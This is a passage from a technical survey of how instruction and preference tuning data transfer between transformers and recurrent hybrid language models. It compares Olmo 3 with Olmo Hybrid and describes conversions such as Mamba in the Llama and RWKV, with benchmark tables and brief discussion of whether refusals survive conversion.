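*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh and British use, on about 116,000 records. These include 15,000 conversations from Nemotron IF Chat, which supply 52 million of roughly 712 million tokens. About 84% of the tokens come from records of an agent working in a computer terminal. Any change in Jupiter-N's chat behaviour would therefore be hard to attribute to the conversations, especially since the base model may already have seen similar data. Zyphra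 took a more common approach in *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026), training its hybrid image models on a collection of open image-and-text datasets, many of which other groups had built for transformers.

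## The same instruction and preference data on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

NVIDIA did not name most of the data in its matched experiment, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has made a similar comparison with data that anyone can download. Its transformer, Olmo 3, and its hybrid, Olmo Hybrid, each have about 7 billion parameters, and Ai2 tuned both on the same Dolci instruction and preference datasets. Ai2 published scores after each stage of post-training, so we can calculate how much the later stages changed each model.

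### The two architectures

Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers. Of these, 24 use sliding-window attention, which reaches back at most 4,096 tokens, and the other 8 can attend to the whole text. Merrill and colleagues replaced the 24 sliding-window layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the 8 full-attention layers. Comparing the two models therefore tests recurrence against short-range attention, but it can't show how a model with no attention would respond to the same data. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), placing an attention layer after every three recurrent ones keeps information from getting stuck in the limited recurrent state.

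When a Gated DeltaNet layer reads a token with a key $k_t$ of length 1, the value stored under that key in its state $S_t$ becomes

$$S_tk_t=\alpha_t(1-2\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t+v_t.$$

On the right, $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the old value and $v_t$ is the new one. Both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and vary from token to token. If $\beta_t$ is 0.5, the new value replaces the old one. If $\beta_t$ is close to 0, the layer adds the new value to the old one. If $\beta_t$ is close to 1, the old value changes sign. Values under perpendicular keys only shrink by the factor $\alpha_t$.

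The change of sign lets the layer track whether a light is on as a story describes someone flipping the switch. Suppose the layer stores +1 for "on", and each flip produces $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ near 1 and a new value of 0. After three flips, the stored value is close to −1, which means "off". The version of Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear lacks the factor of 2, so it can weaken a stored value but not reverse its sign. However, in Merrill and colleagues' smaller test models, hybrids with and without this ability had similar average scores.

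In pretraining, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, with 49% fewer tokens. When post-training began, it led Olmo 3 in all five of Ai2's main groups of tests, though by only 0.5 points in maths. It also led by 1.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the broad reasoning test. It fell behind in maths and on BBH only during post-training, so it didn't inherit those deficits from pretraining.

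### What else differed

The pair is close to a controlled experiment, but Merrill and colleagues changed more than the layers.

| Stage | What was different for Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data mix of the larger Olmo 3 32B; a smoother learning-rate schedule; 30 attention heads per layer instead of 32 |
| Mid-training | A lightly filtered version of the 7B data; doubled batch size |
| Long-context training | No position signal in the attention layers |
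| Think SFT | Additional tool-use data |
| Instruct SFT | Same data |
| DPO | Same data |

They removed the two heads because Gated DeltaNet layers need more parameters than attention layers. The resulting hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.8 billion, and the two train at similar speeds. Ai2 gives conflicting figures for the length of pretraining. Merrill and colleagues report 6 trillion tokens, while Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* lists 5.50 trillion for the hybrid and 5.93 trillion for Olmo 3.

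In the long-context stage, it is easy to mistake a recipe change for an effect of architecture. Attention needs a signal of each token's position. For Olmo 3, Ai2 rescaled that signal with a method called YaRN to cover longer texts. For the released hybrid, Ai2 removed the signal with a method called DroPE, since recurrent layers already process tokens in order. On RULER, the test of finding information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But a version of the hybrid trained with YaRN scored 76.9, so the change of method accounts for 8.1 of the 14.1 points.

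Think SFT trains a model to write long reasoning before its answer. For the hybrid, Ai2 added reasoning for prompts that involve calling software tools, much of it written by GPT-4.1, and repeated each record three times. Ai2 estimates that this enlarged the stage from 45.4 to 47.6 billion tokens. Instruct SFT then trains the model to answer without the long reasoning. Both models trained on the same records in this stage and then on the same preference pairs in DPO. The only differences Merrill and colleagues list between the two SFT set-ups are in how they divided work among processors and saved memory, which should hardly affect what the models learned.

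### Scores after each stage

The first three columns of numbers show the hybrid's lead over the transformer in points. The last two show the change from the Instruct SFT model to the DPO model, calculated from Merrill and colleagues' rounded scores.

| Test | Lead after Think SFT | Lead after Instruct SFT | Lead after DPO | DPO change, transformer | DPO change, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | +5.6 | +4.8 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
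| PopQA (facts) | +4.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.2 | +4.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | +1.2 | +6.8 | +0.1 | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | +0.5 | −3.7 | −12.0 | +18.3 | +10.0 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | −2.8 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +10.4 | +12.1 |
| MATH | −0.6 | +1.6 | −6.7 | +14.5 | +6.2 |
| OMEGA (maths) | −2.7 | +1.6 | −3.3 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | −2.4 | +1.6 | −10.2 | +13.2 | +1.4 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | −3.4 | 0.0 | −13.4 | +16.8 | +3.4 |
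| HumanEval+ (code) | −1.9 | −0.7 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| MBPP+ (code) | +0.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −2.3 | +1.3 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| IFEval (constraints) | +2.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| IFBench (constraints) | +1.6 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | +5.1 | +3.8 | +13.0 | +21.5 | +30.7 |

After Think SFT, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer on knowledge and chat tests but slightly lower on difficult maths. After Instruct SFT, the two models were within two points of each other on 11 of the 15 tests. Their scores diverged during DPO. The hybrid ended ahead on AlpacaEval, with 56.3 to the transformer's 43.3, but behind on BBH (57.3 to 69.3) and on the competition problems of AIME 2024 (10.1 to 23.5).

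The hybrid's MMLU lead over the transformer stayed near five points throughout, so it probably comes from pretraining rather than from Dolci. DPO added slightly less to the hybrid's MMLU score than to the transformer's, which a reader couldn't tell from the final scores alone.

### How similarly the data moved the two models

Instruct SFT changed the two models in much the same way. From Think SFT to Instruct SFT, the two models' scores moved in the same direction on each of the 15 tests. The transformer's scores changed by 25 points on average, and the hybrid's changes differed from the transformer's by an average of only 2.7 points. On MATH, for example, the transformer lost 29.3 points and the hybrid lost 27.1. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit constraints, the transformer gained 3.8 points and the hybrid gained 1.1.

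Most of these changes are losses, because the models stopped writing the long reasoning that helps with hard problems. Part of the agreement therefore reflects a change of format that any capable model should learn. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence of transfer in the second sense, and the sizes of the changes are close enough to suggest transfer in the third. The same calculation isn't possible for Think SFT, because Ai2 tested the pretrained models with different tasks and formats.

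DPO also moved most scores in the same direction. Both models improved on 12 of the 15 tests, and on the other three no score changed by more than 1.6 points. The sizes of the gains were much less similar. The transformer gained an average of 13.2 points on the four maths tests, while the hybrid gained 3.6. A higher starting point can't explain the hybrid's smaller gain, because before DPO it was level with the transformer or only 1.6 points ahead in maths. On AlpacaEval, the hybrid gained 30.7 points and the transformer 21.5.

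The hybrid seems to have learned more of what raises a chat judge's scores and less of what helps with maths. Longer answers could inflate a judged score, but the published comparison gives no answer lengths. Ai2's documents also label the test differently. Merrill and colleagues call it AlpacaEval 3, while Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid Instruct DPO* lists the same scores under AlpacaEval 2 with the correction for length. If the card is correct, length alone is a less likely explanation for the hybrid's lead.

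These results come from one finished model of each kind. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gap of 13.4 points is about four problems. But the hybrid also gained less on the other three maths tests and on BBH, so an unlucky set of AIME problems is not enough to explain the result. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Across the 15 tests, DPO added an average of 8.0 points to the transformer and 5.7 to the hybrid, a much larger difference than the 0.3 points between repeated Tülu 3 runs at a similar size. However, those runs repeated SFT rather than DPO, and their scores varied more on individual tests than on average.

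One run per model is enough to show that open preference data can improve a hybrid in many of the same ways as a transformer, but it is weak evidence that hybrids in general gain less in maths. NVIDIA's matched pair showed no such gap on MATH, though NVIDIA had chosen the preference training separately for each model.

### Possible explanations for the maths gap

Nathan Lambert, who led the hybrid's post-training, describes the results as mixed in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Earlier Olmo and Tülu recipes had carried over to new models with little trouble, but those models differed only slightly in architecture. Most of the early post-training data consists of answers written by stronger "teacher" models, and Lambert's best guess is that the hybrid is different enough from a transformer to need different teachers.

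The stage-by-stage scores only partly support this. If the answers in the SFT data had suited the hybrid badly, it should have fallen well behind after SFT, but it trailed by only two or three points on the harder maths tests after Think SFT and caught up after Instruct SFT. Any harm from poorly suited teachers would therefore have to come mostly from DPO, where Qwen3 32B wrote many of the chosen answers. This is possible because DPO trains on the contrast between two answers, and a hybrid might learn a different part of that contrast than a transformer does. A direct test would keep the prompts, collect new answers from other teachers or from the hybrid itself, and repeat DPO. Merrill and colleagues expect adapted data to help but report no such experiment.

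Limited evidence suggests that training data made for these architectures can help. Ai2's *Latest research* describes StateBench, a November 2026 benchmark that requires models to follow changing information through long documents, and reports that targeted training helps recurrent and hybrid models with longer sequences. Following changing information is a different skill from competition maths, so this result only slightly strengthens the case for better teachers.

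Another possible cause is numerical error during generation. A recurrent layer repeatedly rewrites its state, so a rounding error in one step carries into the next, whereas attention does not change its stored keys and values. Random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. If each rewrite introduces a random error of 0.03%, about what a common 16-bit number format allows, and the layer forgets nothing, the error after 10,000 tokens would be about $0.03\% \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 3\%$. With forgetting, older errors fade and the total is smaller.

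Ai2 ran into a problem of this kind in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the team turned off two features that speed up generation. These were a shortcut for prompts that begin with the same text, and compilation, which combines operations into faster ones and can slightly change how they round. When Merrill and colleagues turned compilation back on but stored the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers, they recovered similar scores, which is good evidence that rounding was part of the problem. Someone who tested the hybrid with vLLM's usual settings could have wrongly concluded that the Dolci data had failed on it.

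Rounding probably does not explain most of the remaining gap. Ai2 had already turned off the harmful features for its published scores, and Lambert reports that the final tests also used the 32-bit state. Rounding errors should also hurt the longest answers most, and the Think SFT models write the longest answers. Yet the hybrid trailed by only 3.4 points on AIME 2024 after Think SFT, compared with 13.4 after DPO. Merrill and colleagues still expect better software to narrow the gap somewhat.

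The effects of the recipe differences before Instruct SFT are harder to judge. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the long-context training may have affected later behaviour. The hybrid's attention layers had lost their position signal by then, and DPO might have exposed a weakness that SFT did not. But the models had nearly equal maths scores just before DPO, so the earlier differences had caused little visible harm until then. Ai2 also trained a version of the base model with YaRN, so it could settle this by tuning that version on the same data.

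The DPO settings may not have suited the hybrid, a simpler explanation that neither account discusses. Merrill and colleagues list a single learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 5, and describe no search for better values. The Tülu 3 experiments showed that DPO can be very sensitive to such choices. Steps that were too large would fit the results better than steps that were too small, since a model's style can keep improving after its reasoning has started to get worse. Steps that were too small should have reduced the hybrid's gains everywhere, but it gained more than the transformer on AlpacaEval, IFBench and all three code tests.

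A mismatch in the DPO stage, in either the pairs or the settings, seems the most likely of these explanations. We cannot distinguish the two from the published scores, but running DPO several times on each model with different random seeds and learning rates would show how much of the gap remains. This would take fairly little compute, since both Instruct SFT models are public and DPO needs only one pass over about 260,000 pairs.

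### Where the pretrained models differ

Ai2 has also compared the pair one token at a time, before any chat tuning. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave both models the same passages of prose, code and markup. At each position $i$, they calculated

$$\Delta_i=\log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

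where $x_i$ is the token that actually came next. A positive value means that the hybrid gave that token a higher probability.

The hybrid's average lead in log-probability was 0.0384 for content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 for function words such as "the" and "of". This means it gave the correct tokens probabilities about 3.9% and 2.4% higher, as a geometric mean. The lead was still larger for content words after Li and Merrill controlled for difficulty, frequency and several other factors. But it almost disappeared where a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the passage, because attention can look up the earlier copy. The lead was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones.

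Li and Merrill then wrote artificial passages to isolate the skills involved. In one, two people with different roles appear, filler text follows, and the model must choose the right pronoun for one of them. The hybrid did better on this task and on remembering which object had which attribute. The transformer did better at closing a bracket or tag opened earlier. All three tasks required information from up to 1,024 tokens back, so which model does better depends on the kind of information as well as its distance.

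The role of attention was clearer in smaller models. According to Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), a purely recurrent model with 1 billion parameters predicted non-repeated content words better than a transformer, but predicted repeated text worse than both the transformer and a hybrid. Purely recurrent models may therefore have more difficulty than hybrids learning from answers that quote the user's request at length.

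These differences do little to explain the maths gap. Written solutions often copy numbers and expressions from one line to the next, and the hybrid has almost no lead on copied text. That alone would not put it behind the transformer, which it matched in maths after Instruct SFT. Better pretraining also gives no initial advantage in the DPO loss, because both models start with a margin of zero.

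We could learn more about Dolci by applying the token-level method to the tuned models. Scoring the same held-out answers before and after each stage would show whether the data raised the probability of the same tokens in both models, which is a much stricter test than comparing average benchmark scores.

### An outside test of the tuned models

Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, tested tuned versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on tasks that combine recall with tracking changes. In a simple example, the prompt gives a long list of bits and several variables, each holding a position in the list. A series of instructions then swaps or reassigns the variables. The model must work out the final position held by one variable, then give the bit at that position.

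Training to reason at length helped both architectures more than anything else. On some tasks, the hybrid reasoning model stayed accurate as the number of updates grew, while the transformer's accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain point. This matches the theory behind Gated DeltaNet and suggests that reasoning data does not remove the difference between the architectures.

The hybrids, though, had only gone through SFT, while the transformers were Olmo 3's final versions, which had also gone through DPO and reinforcement learning. The test capped reasoning at 6,000 tokens and marked an answer wrong if the program couldn't read it. If 60 of 100 answers were readable and 90% of those were correct, the score would be 54%. A transformer that had learned to reason for longer could therefore lose points by reaching the limit before it finished. Rawat and colleagues call their findings suggestive,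 which seems right.

### Reinforcement learning and safety

The last stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives rewards for good ones. The release table on the base model's card lists neither a reinforcement learning version of Olmo Hybrid nor a DPO version of its Think model. Ai2 reports that this stage raised Olmo 3 Instruct's AIME 2024 score from 23.5 to 44.3 and its MATH score from 79.6 to 87.3, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 43.3 to 40.9. Comparing the finished Olmo 3 Instruct with the hybrid after DPO would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of architecture on maths.

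Slow software was one obstacle to reinforcement learning on the hybrid. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a very large number of answers, and the hybrid's small memory should reduce the GPU time this takes. In March 2026, Merrill and colleagues projected that a full run with answers of 32,000 tokens would take 73,800 GPU-hours of generation for Olmo 3 and 93,900 for the hybrid with compilation turned off. Lambert therefore wrote that the hybrid needed more computing power than the transformer. After improvements to the software, Merrill and colleagues lowered the hybrid's figure to 58,900 in April, so the GPU time needed for generation is no longer a good reason to expect worse results from reinforcement learning on the hybrid.

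Safety is a more serious omission. Both models trained on Dolci's safety records, but Merrill and colleagues' comparison includes no safety scores for either. They acknowledge that they have not considered what the change of architecture means for safety. The model card for the hybrid's DPO model lists Olmo 3's safety scores as 89.2 after SFT, 90.2 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning, but leaves the hybrid's scores blank.

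We can cautiously guess from the other results that the hybrid probably learned to refuse many of the same requests as Olmo 3. Olmo 3 had nearly all of its safety score by the end of SFT, and Instruct SFT moved the two models' other scores in very similar ways. But a refusal can depend on noticing one harmful detail in a long prompt, and none of the 15 tests measures that. DPO also had quite different effects on the two models' maths and chat scores, so it could have changed their refusals differently. Since the SFT and DPO versions of both models are public, outside researchers can run the same safety tests on all four.

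## Turning a trained transformer into a recurrent hybrid with public data

Ai2 pretrained Olmo Hybrid on trillions of tokens before tuning it on Dolci. Converting a trained transformer takes much less training. Developers replace some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones, then train the result briefly, often on public instruction and preference data. But the original transformer had often already been tuned as an assistant, so it is hard to tell how much of the converted model's behaviour comes from the public data.

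### From attention weights to a recurrent layer

Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, converted several chat transformers, including Zephyr and Llama 3 8B Instruct, into hybrids with Mamba or Mamba-2 layers. The method relies on a similarity between attention and recurrence. Attention applies the softmax function to the scores $q_t^\top k_s$ to get the weights for its average of the values $v_s$. Without the softmax, and ignoring a scaling factor, the output is

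$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t^\top k_s)\,v_s=S_t q_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top.$$

Because this is a simple recurrent layer, the weight matrices that produced queries, keys and values for attention can serve the same purpose for a recurrent state.

The copy is crude because the recurrent layer lacks softmax, which sharpens the difference between scores. If a query scores 5 against one key and 3 against another, softmax gives them weights of 88% and 12%. The recurrent layer uses the raw scores, which are in the ratio 63 to 37, so it returns a much more even mixture. Wang and colleagues therefore used the copied matrices only as a starting point, and added Mamba's larger state and its learned controls over how fast the state changes. They kept the transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the model's weights.

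They also replaced the attention layers gradually. They first kept every second attention layer and trained the model, then kept every fourth and trained again. With a quarter of the attention left, this gave a perplexity of 2.20, compared with 2.29 for replacing the layers all at once. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Zephyr itself had 2.02.)

### Training stages and datasets

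In the first stage, the original transformer acts as the teacher model. It writes an answer $\hat y$ to each prompt $x$, and the hybrid minimises

$$L=\sum_t\Big[-\log p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards the hybrid for predicting the token that the teacher wrote. The second measures how far the hybrid's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ over all possible next tokens. The MLP layers stay frozen during this stage. Ordinary SFT follows, then DPO, with all weights trainable.

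The datasets depended on the starting model.

| Starting transformer | Teacher | Matching the teacher | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B | Prompts from UltraChat and UltraFeedback | OpenHermes 2.5, GenQA, Infinity-Instruct | UltraFeedback |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Prompts from UltraChat and UltraFeedback | OpenHermes 2.5, GenQA, Infinity-Instruct | UltraFeedback and other pairs |
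| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | GenQA, Infinity-Instruct | No separate stage | Same as for Llama 3 |

The "other pairs" for Llama 3 appear on the model card for Wang's *JunxiongWang/Mamba2InLlama_0_75*, which lists binarized UltraFeedback, Orca DPO pairs and llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm. Judging by its name, the last set contains Llama 3's answers to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a reward model. After one pass over the data, this hybrid scored the chosen answer higher in 81% of held-out pairs.

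Wang and colleagues' formula uses the original teacher as the DPO reference model rather than a copy of the hybrid, so the margin need not start at zero. Suppose conversion has lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and that of the rejected answer by 2. The margin starts at −4, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss starts at 0.913 instead of the usual 0.693. DPO then pushes the hybrid to recover the teacher's preference as well as to exceed it. If conversion had lowered both log-probabilities by the same amount, the loss would start at 0.693 and DPO would put no extra pressure on the hybrid to repair the damage.

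### Chat scores by share of attention

Here are the scores for the versions made from Llama 3 8B Instruct, with AlpacaEval 2 corrected for answer length.

| Attention layers kept | Mamba, AlpacaEval 2 | Mamba, MT-Bench | Mamba-2, AlpacaEval 2 | Mamba-2, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original transformer) | 22.90 | 8.00 | 22.90 | 8.00 |
| 50% | 29.61 | 7.35 | 26.78 | 7.32 |
| 25% | 25.85 | 6.86 | 22.75 | 6.74 |
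| 12.5% | 20.76 | 6.46 | 20.25 | 6.48 |
| None | – | – | 14.49 | 5.64 |

The best hybrid beat the original transformer by 6.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 0.65 lower on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval gain does not show that recurrent layers improve chat, because the hybrid had trained on preference pairs that the original had not, and this training could easily raise its score from an AI judge. Tuning the original Llama 3 on the same pairs would show how much of the gain came from the data, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

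The Zephyr hybrid is somewhat easier to interpret because Zephyr had already gone through DPO on UltraFeedback. With half of its attention layers kept, the hybrid scored 7.31 on MT-Bench, close to Zephyr's 7.34. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.7%, compared with 13.2% for Zephyr. The hybrid's extra SFT data is one plausible reason for the higher win rate.

Chat scores understate what the hybrids lost as attention shrank, because a model can keep a helpful tone after losing much of its ability to reach the right answer. Between the Llama 3 versions with 50% and 12.5% attention, the MT-Bench score fell by 12%, but accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell by 60%, from 67.9 to 26.9.

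### Llama 3.1 before and after DPO

Wang's model card lists scores before and after DPO for the Llama 3.1 versions, which keep half the attention layers. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.427 | 0.681 |
| Mamba hybrid before DPO | 0.400 | 0.621 |
| Mamba hybrid after DPO | 0.461 | 0.636 |
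| Mamba-2 hybrid before DPO | 0.403 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid after DPO | 0.502 | 0.597 |

DPO raised TruthfulQA by 6 points in one hybrid and 10 in the other, taking both above the original transformer. MMLU rose by 1.5 points in the Mamba version and fell by 1.3 in the Mamba-2 version. With one run of each, changes this small are weak evidence that the two recurrent layers respond differently. Both hybrids still scored below the original transformer on MMLU, so DPO did not reverse the loss of knowledge from conversion.

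These changes are evidence for transfer in the second sense on TruthfulQA, but only between two hybrids. The original transformer was not trained with the same DPO, so it is unknown whether its score would have risen by a similar amount.

The hybrids also performed well in chat before DPO. Wang and colleagues report MT-Bench scores of 7.7 and 7.6 for the Llama 3.1 versions without preference training, close to the original model's 8.0. Either the instruction data was enough to restore good chat behaviour, or much of that behaviour had survived from the transformer.

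### The weights, the teacher and the dataset

If a converted Llama 3 refuses to write a phishing email after training, the refusal could come from any of three sources. The original model already refused such requests, and the hybrid kept most of its weights. The teacher may also have generated refusals in the first stage, and the SFT data may have contained more.

Research on ordinary transformers suggests that inherited weights could strongly affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two pairs of transformers, each with a safety-tuned model and a less cautious one of the same design. They copied either the attention weights or the MLP weights from the safety-tuned model into the other, then tested the modified model on prompts that only the safety-tuned model had refused. On 30 prompts from AdvBench, a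 set of harmful instructions, copying the MLP weights produced 27 refusals in one pair and 17 in the other, while copying the attention weights produced 10 and 0.

Size may explain part of this difference, since a model like Llama 3.1 8B has about four times as many MLP weights as attention weights. But conversion normally keeps all the MLP layers, so a converted model could retain many refusals even if the conversion data contains no safety examples.

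The converted model could still become less safe. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes a pathway in which attention detects a harmful request and MLP layers then produce the refusal. Post-training mainly strengthens the MLP layers' role. If this also holds in converted models, replacing attention could make them worse at detecting harmful requests while leaving their ability to refuse intact. Wang and colleagues tested chat, knowledge, reasoning and recall, but not refusals.

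Their ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, do show that inheritance was not enough for good chat. With Zephyr as the teacher and half the attention left, they obtained these MT-Bench scores:

| Training after the weights were copied | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Matching the teacher only | 5.55 |
| Matching, then SFT on OpenHermes 2.5 | 5.61 |
| Matching, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 5.42 |
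| Matching, then SFT and DPO | 6.69 |

SFT and DPO together added 1.14 points, though neither helped much alone. The main version, which also used GenQA and Infinity-Instruct for SFT, reached 7.31. The public data therefore improved chat quality, even though the hybrid started with Zephyr's weights and had learned from its answers.

Inherited weights were also necessary in this recipe. When Wang and colleagues initialized the new layers with random weights instead of copying the attention matrices, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.69 to 1.04, close to the minimum of 1, even though the model kept Zephyr's MLP layers and half its attention layers. The model could not learn to chat from the same SFT and DPO data because the new layers passed on too little usable information.

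*RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) used a different recipe that depended less on the copied matrices. It first trained every new layer to reproduce the outputs of the attention layer it replaced. When those layers started from fresh weights, the results were "consistently worse yet surprisingly reasonable". The Zephyr experiment therefore probably failed because of its short training recipe as well as the missing weights.

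A cleaner test of the public data would start with a pretrained transformer that had received no chat training. Researchers would convert it on generic text, with the original as its teacher, and then run the same SFT and DPO on both models. Neither the weights nor the teacher could then supply much assistant behaviour, but researchers would still need to score both models before tuning because pretraining data can contain instructions. Goldstein and colleagues have released a converted 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, so the most compute-intensive part of this test is already done.

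Separating the effect of the inherited weights from that of the teacher would take four conversions, one for each pairing of chat or base weights with a chat or base teacher. Refusals that appeared only with chat weights, whichever teacher was used, would suggest that the model inherited them. In the closest existing experiment, Goldstein and colleagues varied the teacher's size instead, training one 7-billion-parameter conversion with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and another with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher scored 83.4 on MMLU and the smaller 71.7, but their students scored 66.7 and 68.2 respectively. In such a short conversion, factual knowledge seems to come mostly from the inherited weights. Both teachers were chat models, so the result provides little evidence about the source of refusals.

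### Tuning the original transformer on the same data

In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) at Amazon replaced half the attention layers in Qwen3 models with recurrent ones. They first trained the new layers on about 40 billion tokens, mostly web text, so that the hybrid's final internal representation matched the transformer's. They then trained the whole hybrid on reasoning and instruction data. As one of the missing controls, they tuned the original Qwen3 with the same recipe.

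The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters. Gated KalmaNet is a recurrent layer that takes all earlier keys into account when it updates its state. IFBench tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar constraints on its answer.

| Test | Original Qwen3 | Qwen3 after tuning | Gated KalmaNet hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 31.6 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 37.8 |
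| GPQA (science) | 57.8 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 71.0 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| BFCL v3 (software tools) | 66.5 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 57.4 |
| Average of eight tests | 55.3 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 55.1 |

The tuned transformer and both hybrids scored well above the original Qwen3 on IFBench. At 32 billion parameters, the score rose from 32.6 to 49.0 in the transformer and 48.2 in the Gated KalmaNet hybrid. This is good evidence that a converted model can learn constraint following from the tuning data about as well as a transformer can. The original model's much lower score also makes it less likely that the hybrids inherited the gain.

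The results differed more on calling software tools, where the two hybrids scored 3.6 and 8.4 points below the tuned transformer. Because the hybrids had the same starting model and training recipe, the difference between them suggests that the type of recurrent layer affected the results. The data's effect remains somewhat uncertain because the comparison doesn't include the hybrids' scores just before this tuning, and some of the training may have gone into repairing damage from conversion.

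Which attention layers are kept also affects what the model appears to learn from the data. With 36 layers, there are about 9 billion ways to keep 18 of them. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines the best choice as the one that performs best after recovery training, but there are too many combinations to train them all. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead limited one attention layer at a time to the latest 2,048 tokens, measured how much long-text performance fell, and kept the layers whose restriction caused the largest drops.

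After identical instruction tuning, hybrids with attention in these layers averaged 65.1 in maths and those with evenly spaced attention averaged 53.5, while the transformer scored 69.6. In instruction following, the scores were 74.9, 75.2 and 77.8 respectively. Most of the evenly spaced hybrids' maths deficit therefore came from the choice of layers, but a researcher who had tested only that design could have blamed the data.

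Instruction tuning can also make a converted model worse at handling long texts. More than 95% of the instruction records in this recipe were shorter than 32,000 tokens, and SFT at that length reduced long-text performance by 3–6% compared with the preceding checkpoint.

### Conversion on generic text

Goldstein and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 chat models into RWKV models with no attention. Their standard recipe used DCLM, a collection of ordinary web text, and no chat data. After copying the attention weights, they trained the new layers on 100 million tokens to reproduce the old layers' outputs. They then trained the whole model on another 250–700 million tokens to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, and sometimes added a short stage on longer texts. Converting the 72-billion-parameter model cost less than $2,000.

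This is close to a direct test of whether the student inherits chat behaviour. The teacher is a chat model, but the student trains on web text, which rarely contains conversations in Qwen's chat template. The student therefore gets almost no training in answering users, so any chat behaviour it keeps must come mainly from the original weights.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RWKV conversion |
|---|---|---|
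| MMLU | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.9 | 61.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 79.9 | 50.0 |
| RULER at 16,384 tokens | 69.7 | 16.5 |

The RWKV model retained its knowledge well. By contrast, the purely recurrent Mamba-2 conversion of Llama 3 scored 45.2 on MMLU, down from the original's 63.9, even though it was trained on instruction and preference data. The RWKV model could also write complete solutions to many maths and programming problems, so training on generic text alone preserved some ability to respond to requests. But these tests do not measure conversation or refusals, and the large losses in maths, code and recall make it unsafe to assume that the conversion preserved all of the original assistant's behaviour.

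When Goldstein and colleagues converted the reasoning model Qwen3 8B on DCLM, it fell into repetitive loops in longer answers. They eliminated the loops by replacing 10% of the text with OpenThoughts, a public reasoning dataset. The converted model then produced a reasonable chain of thought, but benefited less from it than the original model did. When they raised the answer limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the original model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 41.4 to 59.9, while the converted model's rose from 25.9 to 27.6.

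### Training on the converted model's own answers

A likely reason for the loops is that a converted model trains on correct text but must continue from its own mistakes when it generates. In a recurrent layer, each mistaken token also changes the state used to generate everything after it. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the hybrid write its own answers and the original transformer score every token. Training then moves the hybrid's probabilities towards the transformer's at each point in those answers.

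The researchers converted Qwen3 4B into a hybrid with 9 attention layers and 27 Gated DeltaNet layers. After initially training it on web text, code and maths, they compared different sources of answers over another 400 million tokens of training.

| Who wrote the training answers | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
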